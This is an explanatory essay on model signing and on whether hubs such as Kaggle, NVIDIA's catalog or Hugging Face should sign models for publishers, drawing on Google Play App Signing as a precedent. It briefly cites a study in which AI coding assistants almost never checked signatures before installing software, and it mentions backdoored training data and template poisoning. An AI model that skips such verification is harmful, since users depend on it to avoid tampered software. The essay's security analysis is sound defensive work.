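# Should Model Hubs Hold the Signing Keys and Sign for Publishers?

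## What a model signature proves and who can make one

Model signing means adding digital signatures to a machine-learning model's files. The signatures let anyone who downloads the model check who vouched for the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Software companies have signed programs this way for decades, but the practice is newer for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced a common format only in June 2025.

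Most people get a model from a hub or a vendor catalog rather than directly from whoever trained it. A hub is a service, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where many publishers upload models. A vendor catalog is a company's curated collection of its own models and repackaged ones from others. The publisher is the person or organisation that releases the model and in whose name users trust it. Either the publisher or the hub could sign a model. The publisher knows what it trained. The hub can see what was uploaded and from which account, and it probably has security engineers that a small lab lacks. The dispute is over whether the hub should sign for the publisher, leave signing to the publisher, or add its own signature to the publisher's, and much of it depends on what a signature establishes, which is less than the word "signed" suggests.

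### Hashes, keys and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is a small configuration file or twenty gigabytes of weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Changing one bit of the input produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files themselves.

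A hash does not show who computed it. If a hub prints a hash beside each download, an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. Signatures address this with a key pair that the signer generates: a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for some data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data. Nobody can make a new signature from the public key, but anyone who can use the signing key can make signatures that verify, including a thief, a disgruntled employee, or a hub that keeps the key for a publisher. The person checking a signature cannot tell which of them made it.

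Users also need to know who a public key belongs to. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Fulcio* explains that a certificate, issued by a trusted third party called a certificate authority, certifies that a public key belongs to a particular entity. Users then need to trust the authority, but they no longer have to collect a key from every publisher.

### One signature for a whole directory

A released model is a directory of files, including the weights (usually in several pieces), a configuration file, and a tokenizer that converts text into numbers. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, people can mix signed files from different releases into a combination the publisher never intended, and every signature still verifies. Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent this, but a small correction to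 the configuration would then mean redistributing the whole archive, and a user who needs one part would have to fetch and check all of it.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids both problems. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing program that lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the whole manifest once. The program puts the result in a separate file, called a "detached" signature, so the model's own files don't change. A corrected configuration file still needs a new manifest and a new signature, but nobody has to download the weights again.

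The signature file has three layers. The manifest is the innermost layer, written as an in-toto statement (in-toto is a framework for signed claims about software). An envelope around it holds the manifest and the signature together. The outer layer, called a bundle, adds what a user needs to check the signature: a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with a log entry. OMS accepts bare keys, certificates that signers issue to themselves, certificates from a company's own authority, and the Sigstore service described below. It therefore doesn't prescribe who should sign, and either a hub or a publisher can produce a valid OMS signature.

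The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends the format. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives practical reasons for hashing each file separately. Computers can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several versions in a repository can check that version alone. The signer can hash very large files in portions. The signer can also compute a root hash, a single hash for the entire list, which other documents can use as a short reference to this exact model.

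A signature covers only the files listed in the manifest, and the signer chooses which files to list. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for the library that implements OMS, leaves out the README file, which is probably harmless. Leaving out the templates that format a user's text before the model reads it is riskier. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through template and metadata files in deployments that sign only some files, such as the weights. Signing the entire bundle, and checking it when the model runs, stops the attack by construction. According to the same paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as code that people will keep editing.

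### Signing through Sigstore

A signing key is a nuisance to own. The publisher has to keep it secret for years, and if it leaks, has to persuade everyone to stop trusting it. Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the long-lived key. Its developers call the method "keyless", although a key does exist for a few minutes. Sigstore's *Security model* sets out the process, which comes to four steps:

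1. Identity token. The signer logs in to an account at a login provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a short-lived signed statement of which account is acting. An automated build job can obtain a token as well, and that token identifies the job.
2. Short-lived certificate. The signing program creates a fresh key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a certificate tying that key to that account. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
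3. Signature. The program signs the manifest with the secret half of the pair. That half never reaches the disk, and Sigstore's own servers never receive it.
4. Log entry. The program records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log to which anyone can add and from which nobody can delete. The entry carries a signed timestamp, so a user can confirm years later that the signing took place within those ten minutes. A publisher who watches the log can also spot signatures it did not make.

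A Sigstore signature therefore binds the manifest to an account. Anyone who can log in to the account can sign in its name, and so can anyone who controls the login provider, so the person checking a signature has to know which account and provider to expect and specify both. In IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its experimental model signing, users check for a particular IBM address and for IBM's own login provider. The signing library has a default method for signing but none for verifying.

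### A small lab releases a model

Take an invented lab, Marlpit, with five employees and one language model. It wants to put the model on a hub. The release has three weight files and a configuration file, and the manifest looks like this, with invented hashes cut short:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 5d1e…a07c |
| weights-1-of-3.safetensors | 91b4…3fe2 |
| weights-2-of-3.safetensors | c860…17d9 |
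| weights-3-of-3.safetensors | 2fa7…e45b |

Marlpit signs the manifest through Sigstore, using an account it keeps for releases, and uploads the four files and the signature file. A user downloads all five and runs the verification program, giving it the account and login provider that Marlpit uses. The program checks that the certificate came from Fulcio and names that account and provider, that the log has a matching entry made during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, and that the signature matches the manifest. Then it hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest.

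If someone swaps a weight file, its hash no longer matches and verification fails. Verification also fails if a file is missing. In Red Hat's demonstration on one of IBM's Granite models, deleting the configuration file produced a "signature mismatch". IBM warns users that added files also cause problems.

An attacker might instead replace all three weight files, write a new manifest and sign it from another account. The signature is then valid and every hash matches, but the account is wrong. A user who already knows which account to expect catches this. If the user copied the account name from the model's page on the hub, an attacker who controls that page can list their own account there. If the attacker can sign as Marlpit, all of these checks pass and the program reports success.

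### What "signed" can mean

A "signed" label on a model page could mean that these bytes came from this hub, that this account uploaded them, or that this publisher made them. People easily confuse these claims, and much of the disagreement about hub signing comes from that confusion.

When a hub signs a model with its own key, the signature proves that the files came from that hub. This helps protect against tampering on a mirror or in a company's internal cache, but it doesn't show whether Marlpit had anything to do with the weights. A publisher's signature has the opposite limitation. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that Sigstore's log records who signed a package but not which registry distributed it, so a signed package uploaded to two registries carries identical signatures in both. A company that allows its staff to use only one approved catalog therefore cannot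 enforce the rule by checking publishers' signatures.

A hub's login system records which account uploaded a model's files. Since June 2026, build jobs on GitHub, GitLab and other systems have been able to upload to Hugging Face by proving their identity instead of presenting a stored password-like secret (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This authenticates the upload but does not sign the model. Hugging Face also shows a "Verified" badge beside commits (recorded changes to a repository) that were signed with a key whose public half is on file in the user's account. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git, the underlying version-control system, controls who may push changes but does not authenticate the named author, so anyone can commit under a celebrity's name. The hub's records link the key to the person, so an intruder who took over the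 account could presumably register a new key.

Most users want to know whether the publisher made the weights, and a signature only partly establishes this. CoSAI ends every claim of this kind with "as attested by identity A". A valid signature shows that A, or someone able to act as A, made the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on A's honesty and security. An insider at Marlpit could alter the weights after training and before release, so CoSAI wants publishers to sign as early as possible and attest again at publication. Signing also does not guarantee that a model performs well or is fair. If Marlpit's training data contained a backdoor, Marlpit's signature on the resulting model would still verify.

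Many users never run the files that the publisher signed. They run quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and which third parties usually make. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded the build environment (compiler, processor type and related settings), so nobody could recompute a copy from the published record alone and compare the two. After supplying two settings that the model pages omitted, the researchers exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on one common type of processor. But whoever makes a quantized copy can sign a doctored one just as validly as a faithful one, so who holds the key to the original matters little to someone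 running a stranger's quantized copy of Marlpit's model.

### Six arrangements

Signing systems differ in who can make a signature that verifies, and so in which of the three statements a user may rely on.

| Arrangement | Who can make a valid signature | What a user learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | Nobody | Nothing beyond trust in the download itself |
| A key that the hub owns | The hub | These bytes came from this hub |
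| A key that the hub keeps for each publisher | The hub, normally when the publisher asks | This publisher made them, if the hub signs only when asked |
| The hub vouches for the uploader's identity | The uploader, and the hub if it misuses its power to issue identity tokens | This account uploaded them |
| The publisher's own key or identity | The publisher | This publisher made them, subject to its honesty and security |
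| Publisher signature plus countersignature | Publisher and hub, each for its own statement | This publisher made them, and the hub received or checked them |

A countersignature is a separate statement by the platform about files the publisher has already signed. Sigstore's documentation uses the word more narrowly, for Sigstore's practice of signing an existing signature to establish when it existed. A hub could attach other facts in the same way, such as the account that uploaded the files or the result of a malware scan.

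The tools' developers left open whether publishers or hubs should sign. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing library, suggests that a hub could verify a publisher's signature at upload, or sign the model itself if it arrives unsigned. Users could then verify the signature themselves or rely on the hub's check. NVIDIA's catalog and Kaggle already use OMS, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Progress has been slower on the users' side. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing signatures when servers download a model is still manual.

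CoSAI goes further than the toolmakers, arguing that signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, while still letting the distributor check claims and add new ones. This is true if the publisher signs with a key or identity outside the hub's control and users check for it. But if the hub keeps Marlpit's key, it could alter the weights and sign them again in Marlpit's name. The signature file would look the same in either case, so a user could not tell from the download which arrangement Marlpit had chosen.

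## The case for letting hubs and vendor catalogs sign

Marlpit might let a hub sign for it because otherwise it would probably never sign anything. Its five employees would have to install the signing program, set aside an account for releases, tell users which account to expect, and get all of this right every time they publish. Few users would notice if Marlpit didn't sign. A hub could do the work once for all its publishers.

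The people who argue for letting hubs and vendor catalogs sign mostly build the signing tools. OpenSSF's case study describes a trial at Kaggle, a hub that Google owns, in which model authors kept their existing upload tools and the signing happened in the background. Every model would get a signature tied to its uploader's account, and nobody would have to guard a key. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), an article about signing for AI agents, says that a lost key can also halt releases and that most teams faced with guarding a key don't sign.

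Software registries faced the same choice earlier. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, distinguish registries where each package's maintainer signs it from registries, such as npm for JavaScript, that sign the packages themselves. Registry signing is easier for maintainers, but users then cannot detect a malicious change made while the registry is handling the package. On Docker Hub, which distributes programs packaged as container images, maintainers signed, but a service attached to the registry stored and managed their keys. The researchers found no faulty signatures there, while about a quarter of the 2023 signatures on Maven Central, where Java developers manage their own keys, did not verify. Docker's tool prevents anyone from uploading a faulty signature, which partly explains Docker Hub's perfect record and is also a fair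 argument for having the platform supply the tool.

### Kaggle's prototype

Suppose Marlpit had used the prototype. It would upload the model with its usual command and Kaggle account. Kaggle would act as the login provider, as Google or GitHub does in ordinary Sigstore signing, and issue an identity token for Marlpit's account. Fulcio would check the token and issue a short-lived certificate. Kaggle would then sign the model and store the signature beside it, and Sigstore's public log would record the event. Kaggle's access rules would determine which accounts may sign for an organisation, so only Marlpit's staff could sign as Marlpit. Kaggle would then verify the signature and mark the model as "signed".

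A user who doesn't want to rely on that status can download the model with its signature and run the verification program. OpenSSF also mentions a notebook, a page of runnable code, that users can open on the hub itself. The notebook is easier, but it's a poor way to check up on Kaggle because it presumably runs on Kaggle's machines.

The design works only if Fulcio accepts Kaggle as a login provider. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* requires a login token, issued under the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, to name Sigstore as its intended recipient, give its issue and expiry times, and come from an issuer in Fulcio's configuration. If a provider identifies people by username, Fulcio appends the provider's domain, so Marlpit's certificate would carry something like an email address at Kaggle. Whoever adds the provider to the configuration has to control that domain. The documentation lists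 Google, GitHub, Microsoft and GitLab among the accepted providers, but no model hub. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the package page for a later version of the signing library, offers developers Google, GitHub and Microsoft. OpenSSF says hubs "should become" login providers, so this part of the design may never have got beyond the trial.

It is also unclear where the signing took place. OpenSSF's case study describes the hub as doing the signing, but Kaggle's *Changelog* records the feature in kagglehub, the program that uploaders run themselves. If Marlpit's computer calculates the hashes, the manifest describes the files as they left the lab, and verification fails if they change on the way to Kaggle. But if Kaggle's servers calculate them, the manifest describes the files as Kaggle received them, including any changes made on the way.

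In either case, signing happens later than CoSAI and the tools' developers recommend. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who worked on the trial, advises people to "sign the model when you train it". Google (2025) argues that signing during training, followed by a check at every later step, would prevent most of the supply-chain attacks it considers, if the training infrastructure itself is sound. A publisher that signs with its own account but waits until release day has the same weakness.

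The prototype did not become a standard part of Kaggle's upload program, kagglehub. Kaggle's developers added signing on 31 January 2025 and made it optional thirteen days later because of a "dependency issue". The changelog records a fix after April 2025 to keep it working with version 1.0 of the signing library. In June Maruseac gave a Sigstore talk about integrating signing into Kaggle "at scale", in the hope that other hubs would follow. In July OpenSSF published its case study, which calls the work both a prototype and a blueprint. A year later, the upload instructions on the package page for version 1.0.2 (Kaggle, 2026) do not mention signing, and the five dependencies listed there do not include the signing library.

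Signing may survive as an option for people who know to look for it, but the scheme was appealing because uploaders would not need to know about it. A software conflict is weak evidence on whether hubs should sign, but it suggests that "no extra work" is harder to deliver than it sounds if the signing code has to run on thousands of strangers' computers.

### NVIDIA's catalog

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and says this made it the first major hub to offer signatures. NVIDIA trains or obtains a model, optimises it for its chips, packages it, and signs each version in the OMS format just before publication.

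NVIDIA signs with its own private key instead of using Sigstore's short-lived certificates, and users verify with NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA therefore has to guard a key, but it is one large company with a security department. Its verification commands also don't check a public log, so they give outsiders no obvious way to watch for unexpected signatures.

A signed model has a "Signed" badge on its details page and in its version history, and NVIDIA's command-line program has a column showing which models have a signed version. To check a signature, a user installs the open-source verification program, downloads the model and its signature from NGC along with NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the check. NVIDIA recommends comparing the verification program against a known hash in case someone has tampered with it. It doesn't recommend a similar check for the certificate, which comes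 from the catalog's own address. An attacker who controlled the catalog could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would still succeed. A company can prevent this by downloading the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through a separate channel, and using that copy for later checks.

The procedure is longer for NIM, NVIDIA's line of ready-to-run model containers. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has the user find a 64-character profile number, look up the matching catalog version in a file inside the container, and then download the model, signature and certificate separately. The container automatically compares the files it downloads with expected checksums, but the user has to check the signature.

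### Meta's model, NVIDIA's signature

NVIDIA illustrated the badge with a listing for Meta's Llama 3.1, which the caption calls an "example NVIDIA model". Describing the model as either Meta's or NVIDIA's is defensible, but a user could easily take the badge to mean more than it does.

A valid signature on this package shows that NVIDIA, or someone able to use NVIDIA's key, signed exactly these files. NVIDIA correctly says in its documentation that users can verify that the files were "published by NVIDIA" and that nobody has tampered with them since. The signature is no evidence that Meta made the weights, because Meta took no part in signing. Meta's name appears in the listing's title and the catalog's folder structure, but NVIDIA chose both. A user who concludes that the weights are really Llama is trusting NVIDIA to have labelled them honestly, which the signature doesn't prove. That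 trust is probably well placed, since NVIDIA would gain little from mislabelling a famous model.

Even so, NVIDIA may well be the right party to sign, because it can vouch for its own repairs to Meta's model and Meta cannot reasonably do so. The worked example in *Model Signature Verification* is a version of Llama 3.1 tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix". (Tool calling is the ability to use outside programs, and bf16 is a 16-bit number format.) The tag suggests that somebody repaired the way the package handles tool calls, whether in a template, the configuration or the weights. A signature by Meta over the whole original release would no longer verify once any file it covered had changed.

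A careful user can partly trace the weights back to Meta. If NVIDIA left the weight files untouched, their hashes in the manifest should match those of Meta's own release. But the hashes will differ if NVIDIA converted the weights or split them differently, and the user then can't tell from them whether the weights came from Meta. NVIDIA could use the OMS format's optional metadata to record which release it started from and what it changed.

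Other vendors face the same problem. Red Hat plans to sign the models it packages as container images and redistributes, according to *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, a ticket in its public issue tracker. The ticket does not settle how to automate this for models that originate on Hugging Face or which signing technology to use. Its completion criteria are also blank, so it documents only an intention. The problem arises on a much larger scale with the quantized copies that Liu and Tsai studied, because their makers are often individuals with no catalog or security team.

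### What Hugging Face signs and verifies

On Hugging Face, the most popular hub, users keep the keys that sign their commits, and the hub documents neither Kaggle's approach nor NVIDIA's. To get the "Verified" badge under Hugging Face's instructions, a user generates a key with GPG (a long-established encryption program), gives it the same email address as the account, and adds a flag to each commit. Hub signing is meant to remove this kind of work. A commit whose signature fails verification is labeled "Unverified", and an unsigned commit gets no label.

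The user holds the key, but everyone else largely depends on the hub to check it. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained that git's own verification command gave different results from the website because some users' public keys could not be found. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing keys but had no date for it. The company also declined to give Schorlemmer and colleagues access to the keys for their study. Unless Marlpit publishes its public key somewhere else, then, anyone who sees a "Verified" badge has to trust Hugging Face that Marlpit signed.

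The badge also applies to a single commit. A model's history can mix signed and unsigned commits, which weakens the guarantee for the model as a whole. If somebody replaced the weights in an unsigned commit and Marlpit signed a correction to its README a day later, the latest commit would still be marked "Verified".

Hugging Face's instructions cover only commits that users sign on their own computers, so they don't settle whether the hub signs uploads made through its website or upload program. In 2023, Schorlemmer and colleagues found signatures on about 1,240 of roughly two million commits, so the hub was almost certainly not signing ordinary uploads then. But Hugging Face's *Commit History* for its own documentation shows a long run of updates by a bot, all marked "verified", without showing whose key signed them. The bot may have its own key, or Hugging Face may have started signing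 some commits on its users' behalf.

GitHub is more open about this. Its *about commit signature verification* explains that GitHub signs the commits people make on its website with its own key and marks them as verified. GitHub publishes the public half of that key, so anyone can check that the signature is GitHub's.

Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes the logins for build jobs that the hub introduced in June 2026. A lab lists in advance which job may upload to a given repository, down to the branch and the workflow file, and the job presents an identity token from GitHub or another provider. If every detail matches exactly, Hugging Face returns a pass that works for one hour and one repository, whereas a stolen personal access token stays valid until its owner revokes it. The hub attributes the upload to a system user labelled "[OIDC]" and records where the job came from. That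 record stays with the hub, so it can't replace a signature on the weights.

The feature does bring a lab very close to signing for itself. In the GitHub example, the lab gives its build job permission to request identity tokens, the same permission Sigstore requires to sign from a GitHub job. A lab with this setup could add a step that signs the model before the upload. It would have no key to guard, and Hugging Face would not be involved in the signing.

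### Six premises

Supporters of hub signing rarely write out their argument in full, but it seems to need six premises:

1. Most publishers will not sign if signing means extra work or a key to guard. (Empirical)
2. A hub can sign every upload without giving publishers extra work. (Empirical)
3. The hub knows who is behind each account. (Empirical)
4. The hub signs only the files that the uploader sent. (Empirical, but users cannot check it from the signature)
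5. Somebody verifies the signatures. (Empirical)
6. It is better for every model to have a signature that depends on trusting the hub than for a few models to have one that doesn't. (Partly a value judgement)

The trouble with long-lived keys is real, but it is a weaker reason for hub signing than it first appears, because publishers can avoid those keys without giving the hub any power to sign. Red Hat complains about long-lived keys and recommends using Sigstore with an identity that the team's build system already has. Supporters of hub signing therefore have to rely on the work that remains, such as learning a new tool and telling users which account to expect. This work may well be enough to put people off. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five systems that sign with accounts instead of long-lived keys, concludes that this approach shifts usability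 problems rather than solving them. But supporters still need separate evidence that such a modest chore stops publishers from signing.

NVIDIA has shown that a platform can sign everything when it controls its own publishing process. Nobody seems to have shown this yet for an open hub. Kaggle came closest, but its developers made signing optional within two weeks. A hub could avoid Kaggle's problem by signing on its own servers, but it would then sign whatever was uploaded.

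OpenSSF hopes that signatures will end the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. Signatures help with this only if the hub has checked who owns the account. Kaggle's access rules would stop a stranger from signing for Meta's existing organisation, but not from registering a new organisation with a similar name and getting valid signatures from the hub under that name. The protection against impostors comes from the hub's vetting of organisations, which it could do without any signatures.

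Users have to trust the hub to sign only what it received, because a hub that issues the identity tokens could sign as Marlpit without being asked. Only someone watching Sigstore's log might notice.

There is very little evidence that people check signatures, and some evidence that their software doesn't. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether AI assistants looked at signatures and similar evidence before installing research software. They opened this evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and checked it in none. Even Fable, the most expensive model tested, opened none in 50 trials. The study concludes that the surrounding software should run the check before every installation, whatever the model does. The study covers software packages, but there is no obvious reason to expect more care with model weights.

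This helps the case for hubs somewhat, because hubs write the download programs that most people use. Kaggle's program has checked downloaded files for damage since December 2023, and NVIDIA's containers compare checksums automatically. A signature check could run at the same point. The "signed" status in Kaggle's prototype is a weaker measure, because Kaggle would check a signature made through its own login system, on files in its own storage, and report the result on its own website.

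The choice is then between many weaker signatures and a few stronger ones. The hub's signature protects against changes made after the files leave the hub as well as the publisher's does, and having one on every model would be a clear gain. It offers no protection if the hub itself is at fault. It can also make signing look more common among publishers than it is, because a hub that signed every upload could report complete coverage even if no publisher had signed anything. To measure what developers do, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) had to exclude the commits that GitHub signs automatically, and fewer than 20% of the remaining committers had any signed or verified commits.

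The argument is strongest for vendor catalogs. When NVIDIA signs a package it has built and repaired, it is the publisher, so there is no uploader to identify and nobody else's name to misuse. The signature needs only an accurate label, such as "packaged by NVIDIA from Meta's Llama 3.1". Users have to place much more trust in an open hub that signs in Marlpit's name.

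## Google Play App Signing as a precedent

Google Play, the official Android app store, already signs apps in their developers' names on a very large scale. It has offered to hold developers' signing keys since 2017 and has required new apps to use this service since 2021. The equivalent for a model hub would be to keep a separate signing key for each publisher.

### Why Android developers wanted help

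Android will not install an unsigned app. When an update arrives, the phone compares its certificate with that of the installed version and refuses the update if the two don't match, as Google's *Sign your app* explains. This check confirms that the update comes from whoever signed the installed app, which keeps an impostor's update away from saved logins and other private data. It doesn't confirm who the developer is, because developers usually issue these certificates to themselves.

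A developer who loses the key can't pass this check either. Glick (2017) wrote in *Enroll for app signing in the Google Play Console* that the only remedy at the time was to publish a new app under a new package name and ask every user to install it. Developers whose keys were stolen had to do the same, and the thief could meanwhile replace the real app with a malicious one.

### The upload key and the app signing key

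Suppose Marlpit makes an Android chat app. Under the standard procedure in Google's *Use Play App Signing*, publishing it goes like this:

1. Marlpit creates an upload key and keeps it secret. Google creates the app signing key, and Marlpit never holds it.
2. Marlpit builds an app bundle, a file with the code, images and text for every kind of phone. It signs the bundle with the upload key and sends it to Google.
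3. Google checks that signature to confirm that the bundle came from Marlpit.
4. Google builds installable packages, called APKs, for different languages, screens and processors.
5. Google signs the APKs with the app signing key and sends each phone the ones it needs.

Phones check only the signature Google adds in the last step. The upload key just identifies Marlpit to Google, so losing it is a minor problem. Marlpit would create a new key, send Google its public certificate through the Play Console (the website where developers manage their apps), and give a reason for the reset. Google would keep signing with the same app signing key, so users would notice nothing. Marlpit's Console account is then presumably the weak point, and Google advises developers to require two-step login for everyone who uses the Console.

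Marlpit can also ask Google for a new app signing key once a year, perhaps because it suspects a theft. Phones accept the new key because it was signed with the old one, in a record that ships with the app. On Android 13 and later, the phone enforces the new key. On versions 7 to 12, Google's Play Protect scanner checks updates instead, unless the user has turned it off. This method can't help a developer who has lost the old key, because the old key is needed to sign the new one.

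A developer can choose the app signing key before the app's first public release by uploading an encrypted copy of it to Google. The developer keeps the original and can use it to sign the same app for other stores, but Google can also sign with its copy. If Google creates the key instead, the developer downloads signed APKs to distribute elsewhere and depends on Google for each one.

Developers can avoid sharing a key by using a different one for each store, but users then can't switch stores without uninstalling the app and perhaps losing their data. XDA Developers' *Why Google Play's APK replacement is scaring some security experts* describes a similar problem for João Dias, who makes the automation app Tasker. A developer who holds the key can send a user a trial fix that installs over the existing app, but if only Google holds it, the phone rejects the developer's version.

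### From option to requirement

Play App Signing was optional when it launched in May 2017, but Android Police warned readers that they could not later withdraw their keys from Google's servers. Google (2020) then announced that new apps would have to use the bundle format from the second half of 2021, and Elliott (2021), in *The future of Android App Bundles is here*, confirmed that the requirement would start in August. Phones can't install bundles, so Google has to build the APKs, and under its design it also signs them. The format requirement therefore also meant that developers of new apps had to let Google hold their signing keys. Apps created before August 2021 may still use APKs that their developers sign.

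By June 2021, before the requirement took effect, more than a million apps were using bundles. Elliott mainly promoted bundles as a way to make apps smaller, by 15% on average, and to let Google deliver parts of them on demand. Many developers therefore gave Google their keys voluntarily, but they got smaller apps in return. A model hub would have to persuade publishers mostly with the benefits of the signature itself.

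Florian Draschbacher and Lukas Maar of Graz University of Technology measured later adoption in *Manifest Problems*. They found that developers had submitted about 1.5 million of 3.3 million free Google Play apps (47%) as bundles. On Huawei's app store, where the format was optional, they found 97 bundles among some 227,000 apps. The Huawei count is a lower bound, because Huawei may use software that doesn't leave the mark they looked for. Even so, the gap suggests that Google's requirement and its delivery features drove much of the adoption on Google Play.

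Signing is separate from the app registration that Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes as a condition of staying on Google Play.

In 2026 Google began using its control of the keys to prepare for quantum computers, which could eventually forge today's signatures. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 is Getting a Post Quantum Cryptography Upgrade* (2026) reported the plan in March. A new app now gets three app signing keys by default. One is an ordinary key for older phones. The other two make a "hybrid" signature for Android 17, which combines an ordinary key with one designed to resist quantum attack. Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* requires the phone to verify both halves of the hybrid signature. If the app is already installed, the key that signed the installed version must also appear in the new keys' history.

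Developers of existing apps can opt in to the new signing method. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* also announces prompts to replace keys at least every two years. Few small developers would carry out such a change on their own, which is probably the best technical argument for letting a platform hold keys. The argument is weaker for models signed through Sigstore, because their publishers have no long-lived keys to replace and could adopt the new method through a software update once Sigstore supported it.

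### A key in the developer's own cloud project

Google also lets developers keep the app signing key in their own project on Google Cloud, the company's computing service. They create or import the key there and give Google Play permission to sign with it. If they turn on the audit log, they can see how the key is used.

Google discourages this. Google's *Method*, the technical reference for enrolling an app this way, restricts it to enterprises whose regulations or policies oblige them to keep custody of their keys. The help page warns that the developer takes full responsibility for signing and that Google loses the ability to:

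- recover the key after a disaster
- regenerate or repair an existing release, so that any fix requires a new upload

Some optimisations and the new hybrid signatures may also be unavailable.

The option gives the developer more control, but Google Play can still sign whatever it chooses with the key. The developer could presumably withdraw permission, but would then be unable to release updates through the store. The log also runs on Google's cloud, so a developer who distrusts the whole company gains little.

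The log may also be hard to read. Google recommends allowing at least 350 signing operations a second, so a single unexpected one could easily go unnoticed. If a hub copied this arrangement, its log would be easier to check, because OMS needs only one signature for each version of a model. If Marlpit published four versions in a year and found five signatures in the log, it would know to ask why.

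### "Will not" and "cannot"

In September 2020 Mark Murphy, who writes about Android programming as CommonsWare, published *Uncomfortable Questions About App Signing*, an open letter to the Google Play team. It quotes a Google developer advocate's promise that Play "will not modify the functionality of your application" without the developer's knowledge and approval. Murphy objected that this was a policy, which Google could change at any time. Because Google held the developer's key, it was able to change an app and sign the result, and Murphy wanted Google to say that it "cannot" do so.

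Murphy worried more about governments than about Google sabotaging its competitors. The letter describes a hypothetical repressive regime that lets Google do business in the country only if Google sends altered versions of an encrypted messaging app to people the regime names. The altered app copies messages from the screen and sends them to the regime. Because Google has signed it with the usual key, the victims' phones install it as an ordinary update.

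Murphy concedes that this could happen even if developers held their keys, because Google could give a first-time user an altered app with a different signature. But phones that already had the app would refuse the update, and a developer who watched for unfamiliar signatures could catch the substitution. Pressuring the developer instead wouldn't help the regime much. The developer doesn't choose which user gets which copy, so everyone would receive the altered app and someone would be more likely to notice.

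The letter offers no evidence that Google had ever done this, and XDA Developers thought it extremely unlikely, since Google tends to leave troublesome markets. But Google has since used its position to add its own code. In 2022 it introduced app archiving, which saves space by replacing an installed app with a small placeholder that keeps the user's data and can download the full app again. The placeholder carries the app's usual signature, but its code comes from Google, which doesn't publish the source. Draschbacher and Maar call this the first time an app store used the power it gained from bundles to change what apps do. Archiving is useful and very different from Murphy's scenario, but Google's build program creates the placeholder by default, which is a fairly loose interpretation of "knowledge and approval".

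Google's engineers answered some of the objections in a November 2020 video, which Murphy transcribed in CommonsWare's *Initial Responses to Uncomfortable Questions* (2020). One engineer pointed out that bundletool, the open-source program that turns bundles into APKs, doesn't change an app's code files except when it merges them for very old phones. Murphy was worried that Google's servers could alter the files afterwards, and did not object to bundletool itself.

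Murphy also proposed a workaround in which developers would run bundletool themselves, sign all the resulting APKs, and upload the set. An engineer replied that this would make publishing "even more difficult for developers", but said Google would look into other options. Google did not adopt the proposal.

### The source stamp and code transparency

The source stamp, one of two Google safeguards relevant to the objection, is a mark that Google still adds to each APK it generates so that people can trace the package to its signer. Android Open Source Project (2020) records that the stamp has its own signing key, and Google's open-source signing library includes a function for verifying the stamp. It may help to identify packages that came through Google Play, but it can't show whether they match what the developer uploaded, because Google adds it after building them. A hub that signs models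 with its own key provides much the same information.

Code transparency, which Google introduced in June 2021, comes closer to what Murphy wanted. The developer lists the app's code files with a hash of each and signs the list with a key that Google never holds. The APK includes the signed list. Google's *Android App Bundle frequently asked questions* presents this as a way for developers and users to hold an app store accountable for the code it delivers.

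It resembles a signed OMS manifest, but it leaves out much of the app. Google's *Code transparency for app bundles* explains that the list covers compiled code in the standard places. It omits images, data files and the Android manifest, a settings file that tells the phone which parts of the app to start and which permissions the app needs. (It has nothing to do with the list of hashes in a model signature.)

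Android doesn't check the list when it installs an app. Somebody has to run bundletool on the APK and compare the key with one the developer has published elsewhere, such as on its website. Murphy's reply, CommonsWare's *Initial Thoughts on Code Transparency* (2021), welcomed the feature as more than expected but noted that Google could delete the list. A user who found no list couldn't tell whether Google had deleted it or the developer had never made one.

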